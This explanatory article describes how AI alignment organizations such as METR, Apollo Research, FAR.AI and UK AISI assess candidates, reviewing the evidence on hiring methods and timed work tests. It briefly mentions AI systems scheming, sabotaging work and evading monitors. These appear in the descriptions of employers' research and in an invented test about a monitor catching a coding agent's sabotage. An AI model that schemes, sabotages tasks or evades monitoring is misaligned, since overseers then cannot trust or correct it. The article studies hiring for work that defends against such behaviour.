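# How alignment organizations assess research skills when hiring

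## What do alignment organizations look for, and what stages does a candidate go through?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from such systems. Organizations in both areas choose researchers and engineers through a series of assessments: a written application, coding or research tasks, interviews, references from people who have worked with the candidate, and at some employers a paid period of real work. Hiring is harder for them than for an ordinary software company because few applicants have years of experience in the field, many of the research problems have no agreed method, and some of the qualities employers most want, such as the ability to pick good research questions and drop bad ones, show only after months.

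### The employers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems and employ safety researchers alongside the people who build them. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) recruited for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads. Their reasons for doing safety research inside such a company included access to its newest models, knowledge of how it made them, and a great deal of computing power.

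METR and FAR.AI are nonprofits with offices in Berkeley, California. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help and how well they can evade monitoring. FAR.AI, with more than 40 staff, works on deception by AI systems and on their resistance to attack, among other things. Apollo Research, based mainly in London and San Francisco, studies scheming, in which an AI system hides that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Apollo used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026).

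Governments hire for this work too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests advanced models and the safeguards around them.

All of these employers recruit from research fellowships, which give newcomers a stipend, a mentor and a few months to do a project. MATS, among the best known, places about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors, and each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research topic. Anthropic runs its own four-month programme, and over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. For *Survey results* (2025), the careers organization 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations how newcomers should build their skills. Several programmes came up more than once, with courses by the training organization BlueDot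 first, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS.

### The abilities they try to judge

Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* asks for "production-grade engineering" rather than academic scripting. UK AISI's *Control Red Team* listing, for a team that attacks the monitors AI companies use to catch misbehaving models, asks for clean, documented code that others can reuse. What counts as engineering skill is changing, though. Farquhar and Shah write that they mostly care how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own.

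Research execution means getting from a question to a finished result, which includes building the experiment and noticing and fixing problems with it. METR (2026) treats research execution, software engineering and "research science" as three separate abilities. In March 2026, METR was hiring mainly for the team that evaluates new models. It wanted people who know how machine-learning projects tend to succeed and fail, and who are not daunted by work nobody has done before. Someone could excel at that job while others chose the research questions.

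Choosing the question requires research taste, or judgement about which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS divided taste into decisions such as which sub-questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to abandon a line of work. A bad choice of problem can take months to become apparent, so in a test of a few hours assessors have to judge the candidate's reasons instead of the results.

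Written reasoning matters because the product of safety research is often an argument. For example, a monitor that catches every attack a team tries may still miss one that nobody has thought of, so somebody has to explain in writing what the tests do and don't show. UK AISI therefore asks for candidates who can critique how an experiment "does and does not support a safety claim", and it welcomes good write-ups in any medium, including blog posts and internal reports.

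The remaining two abilities are independence and commitment to the mission. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications, whose main difficulty was finding people who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. BlueDot attributes the interest in motivation partly to pay, since these small organizations cannot match the salaries of large technology companies. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because METR's March 2026 listing offered a base salary of roughly $286,000 to $503,000, and Google DeepMind, which is part of a large technology company, also puts mission alignment first among the qualities it wants. Farquhar and Shah's reason is that their team gets a lot done because its members broadly agree about the risks. They add that a CV alone seldom reveals this agreement, so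 they ask applicants for a paragraph on why they want to join.

Employers would like candidates who already have most of these abilities. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, including people at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It described hiring in the field as "hyper-selective" and said AI automation is raising the bar for what a human has to contribute. MATS presents its findings as a synthesis of impressions, so they suggest that standards are rising but don't measure by how much.

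### The published stages

Most of these employers describe their hiring process publicly, in varying detail. METR's *Careers* lists several stages, of which each candidate gets "a combination or subset". They include a coding screen (an early programming test that decides who goes further), take-home tasks done alone, and a work trial (a paid period of real or realistic work before the final decision). *Research Scientist*, a repost of a FAR.AI listing, describes a shorter sequence and gives the length of each test. UK AISI's *Careers* gives a general outline for technical roles, and its red team listing gives a more exact one.

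Anthropic's hiring process is the hardest to establish. Its page *Shape how AI meets the world* gives no fixed list of stages for staff and mentions only that technical interviews use live coding tools such as Colab and CodeSignal. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* adds that take-homes may come before the live interviews. Information about length comes only from outside sources. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by the interview-preparation firm interviewing.io, draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* cites a Bloomberg Businessweek report of up to five rounds, including a "culture interview" about values and ethical dilemmas. Anthropic does publish the order of stages for its fellowship, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives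 the same order.

| Employer | Stages in order, with lengths where published | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Coding screen; take-home work test(s); technical interview(s) or assessment(s); behavioural interview(s), about past conduct; in-person work trial, typically about 2 days | METR, undated, as of November 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Programming assessment, 72 minutes; two interviews with technical staff; paid work trial, up to 1 week | *Research Scientist*, undated, as of August 2026 |
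| Apollo Research | Application review; screening call, 30 minutes; take-home, 2–2.5 hours; typically three interviews of 60 minutes; interview with leadership, 60 minutes | Apollo Research, undated, as of October 2026 |
| UK AISI, technical roles | CV and short statement; one or two skills assessments; two to four interviews, one with leadership. No lengths | UK AISI, undated, as of November 2026 |
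| UK AISI, Control Red Team | Initial assessment; screening call; technical assessment; behavioural interview; research interview; interview with senior leadership. No lengths | UK AISI, applications closed 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, software engineers (unofficial) | Recruiter call, 30 minutes; coding challenge, 60–90 minutes; final interviews, 4–5 hours | *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, 2026 |
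| Anthropic Fellows | Application and reference check; technical assessments and interviews; research discussion. No lengths | Anthropic, undated |
| Google DeepMind safety team | CV and note; short screening interview; about four remote interviews; team-matching interviews. At least a couple of months in all | Farquhar and Shah, July 2026 |

A candidate who completes every stage at Apollo spends six and a half to seven hours being assessed, not counting the application. At FAR.AI, the work trial alone can take a working week. Of the employers covered here, only METR and FAR.AI include a work trial in their published hiring process. The others list only tests and interviews.

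Trials at both nonprofits used to be longer. A general listing METR opened in January 2023 describes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and then, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) had a 90-minute programming test and a trial of one to two weeks. The change at FAR.AI may not apply to everyone, since its undated listing for a *Senior Research Engineer* has the newer 72-minute test but the older trial length.

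### Why the cheap filters come first

In nearly every row, the quick, rough assessment comes before the slow, realistic one. Guidance by USA Staffing, the US government's hiring system, calls this arrangement "multiple hurdles", in which applicants must pass each assessment to reach the next.

Employers assess candidates in stages because giving every applicant a work trial would take too much staff time. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants. Reading each application for five minutes takes about 83 hours. Interviewing the best 100 for an hour each takes 100 hours, and giving the best five a work trial with 20 hours of supervision each takes another 100. The whole process takes under 300 hours. Even if work trials were the most accurate of the three methods, giving one to all 1,000 applicants would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time.

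MATS took the same approach on a large scale for its summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied, a language model screened and then scored their materials, about 600 went forward to the streams, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Mentors, whose judgement is the scarce resource, assessed only the applicants who remained after the automated scoring.

If a coarse first filter rejects a good candidate, the more accurate assessment that follows can't correct the mistake. The choice of first filter therefore determines which good candidates an employer loses. FAR.AI starts with a programming test, so it may reject a slow coder with excellent research taste before anyone asks about research. Google DeepMind's safety team starts with a CV and a note, so it is more likely to lose an able candidate whose record looks unrelated to safety.

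### Measuring whether a test works

Predictive validity is how well candidates' scores during hiring predict their later performance. To measure it, an employer compares the scores of the people it hired with later ratings of their work.

The comparison is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose five hires came first, second, third, fourth and fifth on a work test, and a year later their manager ranks them second, first, fourth, third and fifth. The two rankings mostly agree, and their correlation is 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, exactly reversed rankings would give −1, and a value near 0 means that the test ranking doesn't help predict the later one. Real hiring tests have much lower correlations with job performance than 0.8. If the correlation is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, a candidate who beat 84% of the others on the test should, on average, do better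 than about 62% of them at the job.

When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often use AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two people who turned out well had scored 80 and 60, and three who turned out badly had scored 70, 50 and 40. Of the six possible pairs of one success and one failure, the success scored higher in five (all except 60 and 70), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

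Neither number determines where to set the pass mark, and any pass mark produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a candidate who passes but would do the job badly, and a false negative is one who is rejected but would have done it well. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do the job well. If 30 applicants pass a test, including 12 of those 20, there are 18 false positives and 8 false negatives. If a lower mark lets 50 pass, including 17 of the 20, false positives rise to 33 and false negatives fall to 3.

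Whether a lenient or strict pass mark is better depends on the stage. Passing an unsuitable candidate early on leads to one more interview, but doing so at the end leads to a bad hire. *Improving Federal Hiring through the Use of Effective Assessment Strategies*, a US government hiring memo, warns that even one bad hire can create problems for a whole work unit. This is a reason to be lenient at the first filter and strict at the last, at least for employers with the staff time to interview the extra people.

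### Why so much of the evidence comes from fellowships

The employers above describe their hiring stages without reporting how well candidates' scores predicted their later work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of all the material its author could find in late April 2026, reports many gaps in what organizations publish and says the only sources are often outdated or unreliable. MATS is the main exception, having released statistics on several cohorts. It selects people with much the same tools as the employers, including coding tests, work tests, references and a test of research taste.

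MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests the composite score that a language model's grading produced for applicants to empirical research. The score is weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. The outcome is whether at least one stream put the applicant on its ranked list. The AUC was 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The higher figure overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because the score largely decided who reached the streams, and mentors could hardly rank applicants they never saw.

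Both kinds of error appear in the same data. If MATS had passed only the top fifth of applicants by composite score, it would have let through 338 people, of whom streams ranked about 97. Counting a ranking as success, the other 241 or so would be false positives. It would also have rejected about 50 people whom streams did rank, and these are the false negatives. Their true number is surely higher, because fewer than a third of the applicants in each of the bottom three fifths reached a stream, and nobody knows how mentors would have judged the rest. Every employer has this problem, since it sees how the people it hires perform but learns almost nothing about those it turned away.

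A ranking by mentors is a selection decision, and a test can predict selection without predicting the quality of later work. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined scores on a commercial coding test in three earlier cohorts. The scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Each correlation is based on only 57 to 71 people, so the margin of error is about 0.25 either way. The correlations also include only people who were admitted, which tends to weaken any correlation (range restriction).

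Such results may not fully apply to employers. After a closely guided placement lasting months, mentors rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. A permanent job requires more independence over a period of years, and BlueDot's hiring managers found independence one of the hardest qualities to hire for.

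## Which hiring methods predict job performance in general?

There is far more evidence on hiring for ordinary jobs, which personnel psychologists have studied since the early 1900s. Their main tool is the meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies because single studies are small. A typical study covered 40 to 70 employees, according to Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Most of the variation in results between such studies came from chance and measurement problems, but for decades psychologists attributed it to real differences between workplaces.

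### How the ranking changed

Schmidt and Hunter compared 19 ways of choosing staff, from intelligence tests to handwriting analysis, mostly against supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Work samples had the highest average correlation, at 0.54. These are hands-on simulations of part of a job, such as repairing a series of defective electric motors, and are the closest of the 19 to a work test. Cognitive tests and structured interviews tied at 0.51. Because cognitive tests were cheap and suited any job, Schmidt and Hunter treated them as the primary tool and everything else as a supplement. Schmidt's 2016 update kept cognitive tests at the top but ranked work samples much lower.

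Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The table compares their average correlations with those from 1998. The fourth column gives the value that each method's correlation falls below in about a tenth of settings.

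| Method | 1998 average | 2022 average | A tenth of settings fall below | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Newer studies; smaller correction for range restriction |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | Newer studies; no correction for range restriction |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | Newer studies |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | No correction for range restriction |
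| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | Smaller correction for range restriction |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | Newer studies that count experience before hiring |
| References | 0.26 | No new estimate | No new estimate | None |

The figure for work samples changed because the old one came from research that predated meta-analysis. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with one from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. The figure for experience changed because the old one measured whether people who have held a job for longer do it better. But an employer choosing among outsiders needs to know whether experience elsewhere helps, and it seems to help very little.

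The figure for references may be out of date. Schmidt and Hunter warned that it came from studies done before fear of lawsuits led many American employers to confirm only job titles and dates. They also gave 0.44 for a "job tryout", but that meant hiring people with minimal screening and watching them for six to eight months, so it is weak evidence about a two-day work trial. Sackett and colleagues set the 0.44 figure aside because it came from a single technical report on the petroleum industry, with no details of how it was obtained.

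### Range restriction

The figure for cognitive tests fell for a more technical reason, which involves range restriction. When an employer hires people because they scored well on a test, their scores lie close together, so other influences explain more of the differences in their performance, and the correlation between scores and performance shrinks.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants, scores follow a bell curve, and the employer hires the top 10% on the test. The standard deviation of scores (a measure of their spread) among the people hired is then only about 0.41 times what it was among applicants. If r is the correlation among applicants and u is this ratio of spreads, the correlation among the people hired is

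r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)) = 0.50 × 0.41 / √(1 + 0.25 × (0.17 − 1)) ≈ 0.23.

The test is exactly as good at sorting applicants as before, but the employer's own records make it look less than half as good.

Psychologists can invert the formula to estimate the correlation among applicants, but they need to know u, which most studies don't report. Researchers usually give a test to a company's current staff, whom the company chose in some other way, perhaps by interview, so the staff's scores are only slightly restricted. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the interview and the test correlate at 0.50, about the highest figure they found between two different methods, hiring the top 30% on the interview leaves the spread of test scores at 0.90 of its size among applicants. Hiring the top 30% on the test itself would cut it to about 0.51.

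Earlier meta-analyses took u from the few studies that had tested applicants and applied it to all the others. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive tests, only 20 of 120 studies supplied an estimate of u, and 78% had tested current staff. Corrections raised the average correlation between test scores and job performance from 0.29 to 0.62.

The 1998 figure for cognitive tests came from similar steps. The raw correlation was 0.28. Two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at only about 0.60, and correcting for this unreliability by dividing by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The correction for range restriction then raised 0.36 to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues left out the range restriction correction and added data from other studies, which gave them 0.31.

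Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice not to correct studies of current staff for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agreed that range restriction can matter in such studies, but only when the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They found it implausible that the average study met these conditions. Other critics object that the revision involves too many judgement calls and mixes simple jobs with complex ones, which pulls down the average for cognitive tests.

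The objection about complexity is more serious for hiring researchers. On range restriction, Sackett and colleagues seem to have the better argument. When they recalculated their averages assuming the largest restriction they considered plausible, the figures rose by 0.02 on average and 0.04 at most. Newer data also suggest that 0.51 was too high. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 113 studies of cognitive tests from this century, which found an average of only 0.23 even after correcting for range restriction. A possible reason, according to the meta-analysis, is that jobs now depend more on teamwork and less on the individual task performance that mattered in manufacturing.

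Effective-altruist employers relied on the older rankings. 80,000 Hours reportedly kept an excerpt of the 1998 table on its website for years. One nonprofit drew mainly on the 2016 update when hiring two analysts. It added a cognitive test to its application and became somewhat less confident in work tests, but still used them because they resembled the job. In the 2022 averages, the two methods predict job performance almost equally well, and in the newer data, cognitive tests predict it less well than work tests.

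The new averages also don't settle which method a particular employer should use. Structured interviews have the highest average, but in 80% of settings their correlation with performance lies between 0.18 and 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that risk-averse employers look at the low end of the range, where job knowledge tests and work samples do slightly better. Part of the spread probably reflects how well people design and run the assessment. Combining methods also improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a weighted combination of six methods had a correlation of 0.61 with performance, or 0.56 without the cognitive test. Under the older figures, leaving that test out would have lowered the correlation by 0.20.

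### Selecting on several strengths at once

Alignment organizations rarely admit people based on a single score, which further distorts the data. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 on both coding and research, and admits everyone whose total is at least 150. A fellow who scored 55 on coding must have scored at least 95 on research, while a fellow who scored 95 on coding may have scored only 55 on research. Fellows with lower coding scores will therefore tend to have higher research scores, even if the two scores were unrelated among applicants.

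A second strength might predict performance as well as the test does, with a correlation of 0.50, and be unrelated to the test among applicants. If the fellowship admits the top 10% on the sum of the two, the test's correlation with performance among fellows is about 0.14, compared with 0.23 when it selected on the test alone. The test and the second strength then correlate at about −0.71 among fellows.

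The correlation can even turn negative. Suppose the coding score correlates at 0.30 with performance and the research score at 0.60, and the fellowship weights them equally. Among the top 10% by combined score, the coding score's correlation with performance is about −0.12, so weaker coders do slightly better on average. The fellowship was still right to use the coding test, because the combined score predicts performance among all applicants a little better (0.64) than the research score alone (0.60). The weak correlations that MATS found for its coding test are therefore not enough to determine whether the test was useful.

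These distortions are largest when an organization accepts few applicants. Schmidt and Hunter wrote that employers typically hire 30% to 70% of applicants, whereas MATS made offers to about 5% for its summer 2026 cohort. Sackett and colleagues' finding that range restriction is usually small applies to studies that test current staff, not to a fellowship analysing the same scores it used to select people.

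### Do the findings carry over to research jobs?

None of these meta-analyses covers researchers separately. Sackett and colleagues excluded analyses limited to one job family, and Schmidt and Hunter wrote that their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work. Applying their figures to alignment research is therefore an extrapolation, which seems safer for some findings than for others.

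Methods that resemble the job probably predict performance better than measures of general traits. In the 2022 figures, structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples are all better predictors on average than cognitive tests, and Sackett and colleagues attribute this to their closer match with the work. The same should hold for research, but a close match is harder to achieve. An assessor can watch a mechanic repair a motor, but it takes months to learn whether a researcher chose the right problem. Work samples also suit only people who already know the job, which is a problem for fellowships that train newcomers.

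It is less clear how well cognitive tests predict research performance. In the data behind the 1998 figure, their correlation with job performance rose with job complexity, from 0.23 in unskilled work to 0.56 in complex technical jobs and 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. The disputed correction inflated all of these numbers but may not have changed their order. If so, cognitive tests could predict performance better in research than in the average job. But they could also predict it less well, because many applicants for research jobs have already come through selective universities and so probably differ less in general ability than applicants for most jobs do.

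Research performance is also harder to judge. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at about 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. If a test would correlate at 0.40 with perfectly measured performance, its correlation with one supervisor's ratings would be 0.31 in the simple jobs and 0.28 in the complex ones. Ratings of research are probably even less reliable, because a sensible project can fail through bad luck and an important result can take years to be recognized. If two supervisors' ratings correlated at only 0.25, the test's correlation would fall to 0.20. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against a test in research than in a job with clearer results.

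The gain from a hiring test depends on how much output varies between workers, as well as on the test's correlation with performance. Schmidt and Hunter reported that the standard deviation of output is about 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and 48% in professional and managerial ones. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on a test with a correlation of 0.33, its hires should produce about 11% more than the average applicant in the first kind of job and about 28% more in the second. Output may vary still more in research, which would make even a mediocre test worth using.

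That calculation assumes the test works equally well across the whole range of ability. A test might correlate fairly well with performance because it separates competent researchers from incompetent ones, yet fail to distinguish good researchers from exceptional ones. This would hardly matter in most jobs, but it matters a great deal if a handful of people produce most of the important results.

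Few alignment employers could answer these questions from their own records. If a team compared test scores with later ratings for ten hires and found a correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. The margins in the MATS data are wide even with about 60 people per cohort, which is more than the staff of many organizations in the field.

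## What do timed work tests measure?

Alignment organizations have few hires whose job performance they can compare with their test scores, so the case for most of their work tests depends on how closely the task resembles the job and how fairly people grade it. Written tests are common in research, strategy and grantmaking. 80,000 Hours advertises more than three thousand jobs a year, many at small employers in AI safety and related fields. Nearly all the employers it works with use work tests, according to its article *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know*.

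Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has described its tests in unusual detail. Hunt (2021) explained in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* that candidates typically took at least one paid test before any interview. This is still the usual order, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). Most other detailed accounts come from nonprofits in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Few of those nonprofits do alignment research, but they face the same problems in designing and grading tests.

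### Choosing a task from the job

Hunt's team started from a small project it might give a new hire, and usually wrote two or three tests for each job. The early tests checked basic abilities such as writing, while later ones allowed a wider range of answers so that candidates could show creativity and judgement. For a research job, Coefficient Giving might now give candidates some reading and ask them to use it to build a cost-effectiveness model, which estimates how much good a given amount of money would do.

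Grantmaking is harder to test in an afternoon. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a May 2026 listing for work on AI and biological risks, describes a grant investigation as a practical research project on whether to fund something and how much to give. A written test can sample parts of this, such as finding the best arguments on each side and checking claims sceptically, but it can't easily cover other parts of the job, such as building relationships and finding people to start new organizations.

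BlueDot Impact based its timed task for AI safety strategist candidates on a problem it was still trying to solve. It published a page of context explaining that neither it nor the wider field had a solid plan for making sure advanced AI goes well. BlueDot intended to build one by starting from risk scenarios, looking at possible interventions and picking a small set that would deal with all the major risks. Candidates who submitted a start form then received the private task by email and had a limited time to write notes on one part of this strategy. Because they could study the background before the clock started, their notes should depend less on reading speed. People with more free time could still prepare more, although BlueDot told candidates they didn't need to read every linked document.

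A realistic task can still measure the wrong thing. In *Hiring hacks & pitfalls for candidate evaluation*, a recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, lists mistakes the centre has made. Some of its tests were too broad. If a job requires writing clear emails quickly, the recruiter says, candidates should be tested on writing emails instead of on communication in general. Other tests measured too many abilities at once, which made the results hard to interpret. The recruiter also suggests that designers reread a test to check whether it actually selects for people like themselves.

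Some jobs depend on conversation. 80,000 Hours tests prospective careers advisers for about two hours, mostly by having them discuss people they might advise on a call with a staff member. The hiring manager who describes this test in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* thinks employers underuse such tests because they take a lot of preparation and often suit only one job.

### What Open Philanthropy learned in 2018

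*Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes three remote work tests that Open Philanthropy used to hire research analysts in 2018. Some of the material was adapted from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined its tests over several years. Open Philanthropy found the adapted tests fairer and more reliably informative, partly because it had clear expectations of a good answer, but less relevant to the job.

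The team also wrote a new test that simulated evaluating a potential grant. It seemed "somewhat diagnostic" of who would suit the job, but it may have given too much credit to people who already knew particular ideas. The team had foreseen this problem but lacked the time to develop something better.

These are the hiring team's impressions, and Muehlhauser gave no figures comparing test scores with later work. But the team trusted the tests enough to hire one applicant, whose results were outstanding, without the three-month trial it gave others.

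The trade-off probably arises because employers learn what a good answer looks like by grading many of them, which makes an old test easier to grade consistently. But Open Philanthropy was hiring partly for work it had never done, such as evaluating the past performance of its own grants, so it had no finished examples to grade against. Alignment employers are often in the same position.

Muehlhauser thought it could take several more rounds of "testing the tests" to get them right. By 2021, Hunt's team was paying "work test testers" to try new tests before candidates saw them, and sometimes went through several versions of a test in a year.

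### Setting the time limit and paying candidates

Tests for AI safety jobs in 2025 and 2026 mostly took between one and six hours. The Cooperative AI Foundation set one to two hours in its *Research Analyst* listing. BlueDot Impact set two hours in its *AI Safety Specialist* listing and four for an AI governance job it advertised in summer 2025. Longview, which makes grants on behalf of donors, asked for two to six hours in its *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* listing and used paid tests again in a June 2026 round for its *US AI Policy Grantmaker* job. A test at Coefficient Giving might take five hours.

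Fellowships also use timed work tests. GovAI, an AI governance organization, gave selected applicants to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* an automated abstract reasoning test lasting about 20 minutes. Those who advanced took a paid remote work test in August 2026.

The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism recommends software that enforces the time limit. When candidates time themselves, a grader can't tell whether a better answer reflects more ability or more time.

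Payment also affects what a test measures, because an unpaid test of several hours partly selects people who can afford to take it. Longview paid candidates for the AI grantmaker job $100 an hour, compared with $65 in its *Grants and Compliance Manager/Associate*. Kaplan-Moss, who writes about hiring software engineers, sets a limit of three hours and says employers that want more should pay. A job seeker complained about unpaid tests in *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*, and someone who had worked at a couple of effective-altruist organizations replied that the vast majority of the tests they had taken were paid.

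### Writing the scoring guide

A scoring guide lists what graders should look for and describes what each score means. Mieux Donner, a French nonprofit that directs donations to charities it considers highly effective, explained its guide in *From job posting to hire*, an account of its 2026 hiring round. Each criterion had a scale from 0 to 10, with a description of what a 6 or an 8 looks like, because ratings had drifted without such descriptions. Mieux Donner then used the guide to rescore five written applications about a month later without looking at the original scores, and no score changed significantly. The sample was small, and because only one person did the evaluating, the check doesn't show that a second grader would have agreed.

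The guide also gives each criterion a weight. Mieux Donner based its weights roughly on how much of the job each kind of work would involve. But a criterion's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If every candidate gets 6 or 7 for clarity while scores for reasoning run from 2 to 9, reasoning will largely decide the ranking even if the two have equal weight. At one stage of hiring, Mieux Donner had planned to give practical tasks two-thirds of the weight and personality and problem-solving tests one-third. Scores on the tests varied much more than scores on the tasks, so it had to cut the tests' nominal weight to 25% to keep their influence at one-third.

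Grading one subtask for all candidates before starting the next makes it less likely that a strong opening will raise a candidate's scores for everything that follows. The future supervisor graded this way when the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit, hired two analysts. According to *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, a second person graded each submission as a whole to catch flaws in the first evaluation. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, did something similar with short answers on its application form. Each reviewer scored each answer out of seven, and the organization's *Hiring retrospective* reports that all the reviewers thought this improved their grading.

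A detailed grading guide takes time to apply. At Coefficient Giving, grading a full round of tests might take a week. The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism therefore advises test designers to work backwards from the grading, and to give up some accuracy for speed where appropriate.

### Hiding names from graders

In blind grading, someone removes candidates' names before the graders see their work. Hunt stopped asking for cover letters in most cases because their formatting made them hard to anonymize, and had applicants type answers into a form instead. 80,000 Hours warns that candidates sometimes give away their identity by accident, and EAF concluded that employers should remove names themselves.

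At its first stage, EAF graded answers blind, shuffled the order of candidates after each question and made a provisional decision. Its rule was that, after seeing the names, it could let more people through but could not remove anyone. It made no changes.

Blind grading works less well in a small field, where a grader may recognize a candidate by a favourite argument. It also can't stop graders from preferring ideas they already agree with. Its effect on fairness is unclear. The gender ratio of EAF's candidates stayed fairly constant from stage to stage, but EAF had no comparison group. Julia Wise later told EAF of evidence that blinding may lead employers to hire fewer women. EAF took this as some reason to stop, but expected to continue because blinding had taken little time.

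### Setting the pass mark

Hunt's team generally admitted people to the next round only if they met a standard it had set in advance. This makes it harder to change the standard to suit a favourite, but the employer has to know beforehand what a good answer looks like. EAF therefore had an employee in a similar job take its operations test first, to provide a benchmark.

Mieux Donner set its pass marks after a batch of candidates had reached each stage, aiming to pass about 30%. At the stage with the long practical task, it passed 27 of 163, or 17%. Such a target keeps the number of interviews manageable, but it makes a candidate's chances depend on who else applied.

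Candidates just below the pass mark are a problem under either system. Mieux Donner passed a volunteer who was 0.1 points short because it already knew their work, and another candidate who was 0.4 points short but had submitted exceptionally good material. These exceptions may not have been right. The grading error is probably larger than 0.1 points, so there is a case for passing everyone that close to the mark. Passing only the people the employer already knows gives them back the advantage that blind grading should remove.

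### An invented example

In this invented example, candidates for a research job get two hours to judge a claim in a four-page summary of a study, in at most 600 words. The study is about a monitor, a program that watches an AI coding agent for sabotage. The claim is that the monitor catches 95% of sabotage, so a company needs to check only the tasks the monitor flags.

According to the summary, the monitor caught 38 of 40 staged attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary tasks. The researchers adjusted the monitor until it did well on those same 40 attacks, according to a paragraph on methods. Candidates must say whether the evidence supports the claim, how sure they are and what they would check next.

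Answer A is fluent and uses all 600 words. It cites related research from memory and gives equal space to seven limitations, including the small number of attacks. It concludes that the monitor is promising but needs further study, and it never mentions the adjustment.

Answer B is 350 words long and breaks off in the middle of a list. The candidate starts by rejecting the claim with 85% confidence, because a monitor adjusted to fit 40 attacks will probably do worse on new ones. They calculate that 10,000 ordinary tasks would produce about 500 false alarms, and they propose testing the unchanged monitor on attacks written by outsiders. They ran out of time before working out that, even without the adjustment, catching 38 of 40 attacks would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

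| Criterion | Weight | Description of a 3 | Description of a 9 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weakness | 40% | Lists only general limitations | Finds the adjustment and explains why 95% is probably too high | 3 | 9 |
| Use of numbers | 20% | Repeats figures from the summary | Works out the margin of error and the number of false alarms | 3 | 6 |
| Verdict | 25% | Gives no clear verdict | Gives a verdict, a level of confidence and a useful next check | 3 | 9 |
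| Clarity | 15% | Argument is hard to find | Argument is clear on first reading | 9 | 5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | | | 3.9 | 7.8 |

B scores far higher than A under the guide because most of the weight is on reasoning. A grader going by overall impression might prefer A, which is more polished and shows more knowledge of the field. But the guide's designer may have missed the most important flaw, and a candidate who found it would score badly on the first criterion unless the guide allowed credit for it. This is one reason to have outsiders try the test first.

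### Objections to timed tests

Short tests may favour people who think quickly over those who do better when they have weeks to work on a problem. 80,000 Hours responds that the time pressure is intentional. Employers often set more work than anyone can finish to see what candidates do first.

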